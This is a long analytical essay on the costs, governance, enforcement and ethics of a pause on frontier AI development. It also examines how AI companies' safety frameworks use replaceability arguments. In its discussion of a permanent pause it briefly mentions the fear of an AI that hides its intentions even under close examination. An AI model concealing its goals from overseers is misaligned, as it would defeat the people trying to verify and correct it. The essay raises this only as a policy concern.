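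The debts could be the larger problem. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that American data centres will need $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. In 2026 the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, so more of the money now comes from loans, leases and private funds. Some of these arrangements make it hard to see who would bear the losses. If a sudden halt made the buildings they had financed useless, lenders might cut back on other loans too, and Furman's estimate of half a point would be too optimistic.

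A halt to training alone would do much less damage than a halt to chip production. In September 2026, Bernstein analysts argued that running models already created more demand for AI chips than training them did, and that supply could not keep up (Caixin, *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌*, 2026). Companies that had to stop training could use their training chips to serve customers instead. If chip production stopped as well, the price of using existing models would probably rise as demand grew. Governments could limit the increase by allowing new chips that only run approved models, but inspectors would then have more to monitor.

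Investors seem to expect a slowdown to help some companies and hurt others. On September 14, after Amodei called for one, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. One explanation is that the companies buying the chips might earn more if they could spend less on them. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, supports the idea that some of this spending is wasteful. In its model, firms competing for a market in which the winner takes most of the revenue invest more than the technology is worth to society. Some of shareholders' losses from a pause would therefore not be losses to the public.

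When a podcast host told Senator Sanders that stopping all AI data centres would immediately cause a recession, he accepted this worst-case forecast and replied that "maybe they should have thought about that" before investing so heavily (Tangermann, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*). That answer does little for construction workers and pension savers, who did not make those decisions. A better answer would have been that the available estimates suggest a slowdown rather than a recession, and that a government could reduce the shock by phasing in the limits.

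### Who would control the chips

A body that can approve or refuse training runs decides who gets better AI. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical staff would presumably judge requests for exceptions, such as one for a large medical model, subject to an American or Chinese veto. The two countries could check each other, but the rest of the world would have little protection if both wanted an exception for themselves.

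Freezing the stock of chips would also freeze its distribution among countries. The United States has over 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, so most other countries would have to accept a permanent shortage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to acquire them. India called this discriminatory, refused to sign and built its own bomb. A pause agreement could offer countries shut out of AI access to computing power in monitored centres, much as the nuclear treaty promised its members help with civilian reactors.

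Established companies would benefit too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep selling their models while the law stopped newcomers from training better ones. Governments could respond by regulating prices or by requiring companies to license their models to competitors.

PauseAI says it does not want to put AI development under a single organisation. It accepts that one project would be easier to control, but calls such a project a "single point of failure" that greedy or foolish people could exploit. It would leave any decision about a joint international project until after countries had agreed to pause. This position addresses who would build AI later, but somebody would still have to control inspections and exceptions during the pause.

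Collecting chips in known places makes them easier to inspect but also easier to seize. A government that abandoned the treaty, or a faction that took power in a coup, would know where to find them. This danger is limited while the permitted models are fairly weak, and it has to be weighed against the danger of a race, in which a single company or state might win control of a superintelligence and face no outside authority. A pause would probably concentrate less power than a race would, provided that the exceptions stayed narrow and governments did not secretly exempt their armed forces.

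### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Inspecting a few hundred data centres is a modest intrusion, but Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* explains how policing a technology could become far more oppressive. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both beneficial and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

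He illustrates this with an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not ban such common materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

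- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People have such varied motives that at least a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

To survive a black ball like the home-made bomb, governments would have to stop practically every attempt before it succeeded. Bostrom thinks that might require watching everyone all the time. He imagines a "freedom tag", worn around the neck, that continuously sends video and sound to computers, which alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He does not recommend introducing it, and he warns that a government could use such a system to make tyranny permanent. He also does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

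The hypothesis does not justify surveillance on that scale for AI as long as dangerous AI requires large data centres. Only states and big companies can then build it, and the relevant weakness is the lack of global coordination. A treaty with inspections could address that without anyone watching private citizens. This changes as better methods reduce the computation needed. The table shows how many H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could complete the training in a year, again assuming that superintelligence would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods.

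| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed today | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 79,000 | 21,000 | 5,700 |
| 1.9-fold | 79,000 | 3,200 | 130 |
| 3-fold | 79,000 | 330 | 1 or 2 |

After ten years, inspectors could still concentrate on data centres in the top row, but in the bottom row they would have to find every pair of chips in the world. AI would then be much like Bostrom's home-made bomb, except that someone who built it in the mistaken belief that it was safe could do as much harm as someone malicious.

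To maintain a long pause, governments would have to either restrict research, which means monitoring perhaps tens of thousands of scientists and limiting what they publish, or let methods improve and eventually monitor far more people's computers. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued in 2023 that keeping AI from being built for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called this conclusion uncertain. He pointed out that even if a ban on chip production made computing ten times as expensive, the usual fall in hardware prices would cancel the effect in about a decade.

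His argument is strong against a pause of several decades, but much weaker against one of five years. It also assumes that hardware keeps improving, which a treaty could try to prevent. It does show that the harm to civil liberties grows the longer a pause lasts, even if the written rules stay the same.

### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Barnett's larger worry is that governments might never lift a pause, even one they had meant to be short. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years without a fixed end date. A parliament might pass an indefinite ban or keep extending a temporary one, as Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on older reactors turned into a decision to close them all. Regulators might also set requirements so strict that they amounted to a ban. Barnett thinks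 this is roughly what happened to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

He gives two reasons to expect the same for AI. First, many people fear an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination, and he knows of no way to strictly prove that a system isn't doing this. If governments demanded proof, they might wait for decades. Second, the overhang would grow during the pause, so ending it would look more dangerous each year, and governments could become more nervous about doing so.

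PauseAI replies that countries should state from the start the conditions for resuming development, and that it wants to ban only the largest general models, so AI as a whole need not become taboo. The reply works only if developers can meet those conditions. The group's stricter condition, "provably safe" AI, is close to the standard that Barnett expects nobody to reach. Broad agreement among experts, its looser condition, is easier to meet, though people who have spent years warning about AI might be slow to agree.

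Some pauses on research have ended, including the one on recombinant DNA and the first American pause on gain-of-function funding. In both cases, scientists wanted to resume and had worked out rules for doing so. AI companies would have an even stronger financial interest in resuming, and the draft treaty would let any country leave after a year's notice. Barnett's arguments that a pause could become permanent and that it would need a global police state are also in tension. If a pause needed a police state to survive, governments would be unlikely to drift into a permanent one, because they would have to keep choosing it at great expense.

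Still, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can matter a great deal to someone who takes the impersonal view. Suppose never building superintelligence would forfeit half the value of humanity's future. A 10% chance of a permanent ban would then be as bad as five percentage points of extinction risk, enough to cancel the benefit of many pauses. This comparison overstates the harm of a pause in one respect, because later generations could repeal a ban but could not reverse extinction. A treaty that lapsed unless members voted to renew it could make a permanent ban less likely, but it would also make the pause more likely to end early.

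### Pandemics and other dangers during the wait

During a pause, the world would remain exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes that better AI might help prevent. If these dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, the chance over a 20-year pause is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. A pause that lowered the risk from AI by five percentage points would still be well worth it. At 1% a year, the chance over 20 years is about 18%, and the same pause would do more harm than good.

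The next table gives the longest pause that the other dangers would not outweigh, on the assumption that superintelligence would eliminate them completely.

| Yearly risk from other dangers | AI risk falls by 1 point | By 5 points | By 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 years | 513 years | 1,054 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 51 years | 105 years |
| 1% | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |

The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. He puts the total risk from dangers other than AI at about 9% over a century, or a little under 0.1% a year. Most of that risk comes from engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies, and very little comes from natural disasters. These figures are personal judgements, like the estimates of AI risk, but a risk near 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century, which few people who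 study the question believe.

The table's estimate of what a pause would forgo is also too high. Superintelligence might prevent only some of the other dangers. If it removed half of them, the longest worthwhile pauses would roughly double. During a pause, existing models could still help scientists design vaccines and spot outbreaks. AI can also increase the danger of pandemics, because a model that helps researchers understand viruses may also help someone build one. If stronger models would aid attackers more than defenders, a pause would make the world safer from pandemics too. On these numbers, other dangers are a good reason to avoid a pause of many decades but a weak reason to avoid one of five or ten years, unless the pause would hardly reduce the risk from AI.

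### Could enforcement lead to war?

The op-ed from the R Street Institute also objected to enforcing a pause with airstrikes. Yudkowsky had just written in *Time* magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He thought they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, because humanity could survive a war but not a superintelligence.

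Whether that reasoning holds depends on how much extinction risk the pause would remove and how much it would raise the risk of war. If a nuclear war would kill a quarter of humanity, a 4% chance of one would kill as many people on average as one percentage point of extinction risk. A pause that removed five points of extinction risk would therefore save lives unless enforcing it raised the chance of such a war by more than 20 points. If the pause removed only half a point, a two-point increase would be enough to cancel the benefit. Yudkowsky can tolerate a large risk of war because he is almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone.

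PauseAI is more restrained and thinks economic sanctions may be enough to enforce a treaty, though military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. It does not explain how to keep such an intervention from escalating. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies partly on members' promises not to treat a strike as aggression, but a promise made in peacetime might not restrain a nuclear power whose territory was under attack.

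The risk of enforcing a treaty by military force depends heavily on the target. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither attack led to a wider war. Both countries were much weaker than Israel and had no nuclear weapons. Members of an AI treaty could probably act against a small state in the same way, but bombing data centres in the United States or China would risk the nuclear war in the example. For these two countries, which matter most, the realistic penalty for cheating is sanctions, sabotage or a resumed race.

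A strike might also be a mistake. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they believed it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Investigators later found no stockpiles, and the war killed well over 100,000 people. A secret data centre would be harder to identify than a reactor, because ordinary data centres contain the same equipment.

Countries could go to war over AI even without a pause. A government that thought its rival was about to build superintelligence might attack first, with no inspectors to check whether it was right. Only the war risk that a pause adds to that of a race therefore counts against it. A pause might even reduce the total risk if inspections were good enough to dispel false alarms. The most dangerous arrangement would be a treaty that authorised force but gave its members no reliable way to check their suspicions.

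## Is it permissible to add to a risk that others would create anyway?

Until governments agree on a pause they can verify, each AI company has to decide what to do while its rivals continue. Amodei predicts that these rivals would build advanced AI nearly as fast. A company needs a moral premise as well as this prediction to conclude that it may build advanced AI too, and philosophers have debated that premise for fifty years.

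### The replaceability argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. If we do not build advanced AI, somebody else will, and the danger will be about the same.
2. Our building it therefore makes the outcome no worse.
3. An act that makes the outcome no worse is not wrong.
4. Therefore we may build it.

People have long defended working on weapons or selling arms in the same way. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He thought most people would not take it very seriously in such cases, but that anyone who judges acts mainly by the difference they make would find it hard to refute.

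Glover separated this argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To rebut that claim, he imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each plainly harms one villager. If each instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager could notice what any one bandit did, yet the villagers all go hungry as before. Glover concluded that when small harms add up, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, even if it is imperceptible. He called this the *principle of divisibility*.

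He did not apply it to cases where contributions have no effect until they reach a threshold. One more vote for a losing candidate, for example, does not produce a fraction of a victory. AI could resemble either case. If each developer's models create separate dangers, the risks add up like the stolen beans. If the only danger is the first superintelligence, and several companies are about to build it, one company's withdrawal may not reduce the risk.

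Glover thought that even then, a refusal can have side effects. In a passage that Stafforini quotes, he wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He also considered the danger that people would use the argument to excuse terrible behaviour. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he discussed whether those entitled to use the argument should keep it secret. AI companies can hardly keep it secret, because they have to justify themselves to employees and governments, and their competitors can use any justification they make public.

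Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejected the premise that an act cannot be wrong if it makes no difference. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say the man would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here means both shooters.

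### Five companies with the same excuse

Suppose that only five companies can build superintelligence, and that the first launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, whichever company makes it. The directors of one company reason that the other four will proceed, so the risk would still be 10% if they stopped, and they conclude that they add nothing to it. The directors of the other four companies reason the same way. By this reasoning the five contributions add up to zero, but the risk is still 10%, or 800 million expected deaths.

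Each board's arithmetic is correct, but each treats the other four boards' decisions as fixed. By Parfit's test, the five companies create the whole risk together, because the smallest group that could prevent the harm is all five.

Dividing the risk equally would assign two percentage points to each company. That might be a fair way to share legal liability, but Parfit showed that it can be a bad guide to action. Suppose four people are needed to rescue 100 trapped miners. You could be the fourth, or you could save ten other people alone while a fifth volunteer took your place. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, joining the rescue counts as saving 25 people, and saving the others counts as only ten. Yet if you join, those ten people die and no additional miners are saved. What others would do can therefore matter a great deal, and a company may take it into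 account, but not conclude from it that it has no responsibility for what the group does.

Each company therefore has a duty to help the group stop, which it would not fulfil by stopping alone. A company that offers to stop if the others do, and campaigns for an agreement, is doing part of what the five together ought to do. One that lobbies against an agreement is helping to prolong the behaviour by its rivals that it cites as an excuse.

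Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) describes the view that failing to do one's part when others are cooperating can be unfair, even if it doesn't affect the outcome or burden anyone. On this view, fairness gives a company little reason to stop developing AI first, but a strong reason to stop once the others have.

### How replaceable is a company?

The case so far assumes that the other four are certain to go ahead. Suppose instead that each has some chance of proceeding, independently of the rest. One company's decision then matters only if all four others stop, and its launch adds the following number of deaths on average:

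| Chance that each rival proceeds | Chance that all four stop | Deaths added on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | 50 million |
| 80% | 0.16% | 1.3 million |
| 90% | 0.01% | 80,000 |
| 99% | 0.000001% | 8 |

Parfit warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are very high, and the middle rows show why. A board that is 90% sure about each rival might call its contribution negligible, even though it is equivalent to killing 80,000 people.

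The independence assumption probably makes the numbers too low, because companies watch one another. If one company's withdrawal had a 1% chance of leading the other four to stop, it would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and prevent eight million deaths on average. So for most of these boards, influencing the others matters more than the remote chance of being the only company left.

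Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe apply a similar thought to speech. In about 2023 they complained that many people in AI safety privately wanted all progress towards AGI to stop but publicly supported only milder policies that they thought feasible, which made a stop look more extreme than it was. Leahy and Gabe call this lying. A commenter replied that somebody who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. The commenter is right that this isn't lying, but the complaint still has some force. If every company would prefer a worldwide stop and none says so, each will overestimate how determined the others are to continue.

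Courts have also examined the argument that someone else would cause the same harm anyway. When the US Bureau of Land Management leased land for coal mining in Wyoming, it assumed that refusing the leases would not reduce emissions because other mines would supply the same coal. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected this assumption as irrational, because less coal from Wyoming would raise the price of coal and some customers would burn less.

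If an AI company stopped its work, others could replace some of what it uses more easily than the rest. Its chips are highly replaceable while demand exceeds supply, because rivals would buy any it gave up. Its researchers are only partly replaceable, because some would leave the field and the others would take time to become useful elsewhere. New ideas may be the least replaceable, especially the leading company's, because followers make much of their progress by copying them. The leading company therefore has the weakest claim that others would do the same thing just as soon.

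### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

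When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models with the same capabilities. OpenAI does not explain whether a higher baseline calls for stronger or weaker safeguards.

The second rule is more explicit. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements in that area. It sets three conditions:

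- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. It is stricter than a promise to match the competition, but the minimum it sets depends on the rival that triggered it. If that rival has almost no safeguards, it is easy to have stronger ones, and only the first condition is much of a constraint.

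According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. It was still using the old version on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

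### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

Anthropic used to make a stricter promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The person who led the rewrite points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepts that people could easily have thought it was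 binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the second list unilaterally. What it promises about delay depends on its rivals:

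| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor at the same level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
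| A close competitor goes ahead without strong safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from what the policy leaves out. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the list does not cover. The first two promises apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or whose help had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

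Anthropic restricts how it may use the replaceability argument. If the industry's total risk is high and the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own marginal risk is small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its own efforts to obtain regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive cannot approve it without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The company also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the company's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk in its August report.

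In the policy, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may be unavoidable for Anthropic, but the companies that build the systems could avoid them, and so could governments. In the five-company case, every board could use the same definition to describe the entire danger as unavoidable.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards to the industry as a whole, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers used them. It also said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. This leaves DeepMind more discretion than OpenAI's three conditions leave OpenAI.

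### The total can rise one small step at a time

If each company may weaken its safeguards when another does, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose that each of the five companies weakens its safeguards enough to add 0.2 percentage points of risk, and judges that this increase is not meaningful. If all five do this once, the risk rises by one percentage point, and after ten such rounds it has risen by ten. At every step, the company making the change could still be more careful than the one it was responding to.

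AI companies already measure some risks against a fixed baseline. OpenAI judges whether a model gives dangerous help to a novice weapon-maker by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. For one of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison. These comparisons do not become more lenient as rivals release stronger systems. A company could treat safeguards the same way by adding up every relaxation since a given date, including its rivals', and refusing to exceed a set total. It would then have to stop relaxing its safeguards at some point, even if its rivals did not.

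Anthropic replies that stopping could make matters worse. It argues in the policy that if careful developers paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Amodei went further in November, writing that Anthropic could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without the company. That would make its marginal risk negative, which is a much stronger defence than saying that somebody else would do the same.

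The philosopher Bernard Williams described this predicament in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. Williams thought utilitarianism was defective because it so readily implies that George should accept, as if it did not matter to him that he would be making the weapons himself. But with billions of lives at stake, a company's refusal to develop AI would be hard to defend if it kept the company's conscience clear but made extinction more likely.

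The defence depends on whether the careful company lowers the risk by possibly launching first more than it raises the risk by speeding up the race. Suppose the risk is 8% if the careful company launches first and 12% if a rival does, and the careful company has an even chance of winning. The risk is then 10% with that company in the race. Without it, the risk is 12% minus any reduction from a slower race. The company should leave if the slower race would cut the risk by three percentage points, but stay if the cut would be only one point. Amodei says that Anthropic's record, which includes giving up revenue and parts of its lead, supports the strategy, but we can't tell from that record how fast AI would have advanced without the company.

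A board is also a poor judge of how careful its own company is, since five companies can each believe they are the most careful and at most one can be right. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build advanced AI first, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly over safety.

Developers also usually have options between racing at full speed and leaving. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November and also delayed pretraining. Neither company waited for all its rivals to do the same. The fear of falling behind is a better reason against a long unilateral stop than against a delay of weeks.

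### Who may impose a risk on everyone?

Even a company with a negative marginal risk takes part in an activity that endangers people who never agreed to it. Everyone imposes some risk on strangers, for instance by driving, so imposing risk cannot always be wrong. Philosophers have given three main accounts of when it is permissible.

One view is that imposing a risk is permissible if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Bostrom's person-affecting models suggest that a large risk from superintelligence could pass this test for humanity as a whole. But a company that relies on replaceability cannot use this result. If rivals would build the same technology anyway, they would also deliver the same cures, so the company's marginal benefit is as small as its marginal risk. The company has to compare marginal risk with marginal benefit, or total risk with total benefit, because comparing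 the total benefit of AI with one company's small share of the risk would make almost any project look worthwhile.

The benefits and harms also fall on different people. At HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million per death prevented, a company that added half a percentage point of extinction risk would impose a cost of £40 trillion, many times Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation. The company could not insure against that loss or compensate the dead.

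On the second account, imposing a risk is permissible only if the people exposed to it consent. Climbers accept the danger of climbing, but people cannot avoid the risk of extinction from AI by not using it. Actual consent is too strict a test, because eight billion people cannot all be asked, young children could not answer, and letting any one person refuse would rule out aviation as well as AI. It would also rule out a pause, since some patients who die waiting for better medicine would have preferred to take the risk.

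Governments already make such decisions. Drug regulators keep untested medicines off the market even though some patients die before the medicines are approved. People accept this largely because the regulator answers to a government they can vote out. But an elected government can consent only on behalf of its own citizens, so an American president, however large his majority, could not accept a risk of extinction for Kenyans.

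On the third account, whether someone may impose a risk depends on whether the risk is part of a fair arrangement. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that drivers may expose one another to ordinary danger because the risk is mutual, but that someone who exposes others to much more danger than they create in return owes compensation for the harm. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

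AI development does not currently meet this standard. A few thousand people at a handful of companies create most of a danger that everyone bears. A farmer in Malawi faces the same chance of extinction as an Anthropic shareholder, but is less certain to share in the benefits and has no vote in the countries that could regulate the company. A fairer arrangement would give those at risk some representation, publish the evidence, share the gains and let somebody outside the industry stop the work. A pause run by the US and China, each with a veto, would also fall short on representation, though it would impose a smaller risk of extinction if it worked.

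Countries have objected to such risks before. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, which spread radioactive fallout across borders. France could have argued that its tests added only marginal risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union had already released far more fallout. The court told France to avoid further tests that deposited fallout on the two countries' territory while it considered the case. France tested anyway, but in 1974 it announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and the court dropped the case. Australia and New Zealand had no veto over the atmospheric tests, but they helped to end them, even though each new test added only slightly to the danger.

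### What opinion polls can justify

Polls are the closest thing to asking everyone. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of American respondents were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. Both polls predate the breakouts of 2026, which have probably increased concern.

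The wording of a poll affects how much support it finds. In 2023 about 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause when YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. The research group Rethink Priorities used a more neutral description and found 51% in favour and 25% against. The institute's figure of 64% combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe with people who would never allow it, so it does not show majority support for a permanent ban. Such questions also usually don't mention the drawbacks a pause might have, such as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead.

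Within those limits, the polls are good evidence that AI companies cannot claim the tacit consent of the American public. They also suggest that many voters would support a government that slowed development. They are not evidence about the size of the risk, since most respondents have no special knowledge of it. Americans are also only about 4% of the people who would bear that risk.

Majority support also does more to justify forbidding superintelligence than to justify building it. A democratic majority may forbid a dangerous activity within its own country, as it does with many others. But if opinion reversed and 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, they would still have no right to gamble with the lives of the other 36%, or of everyone abroad.
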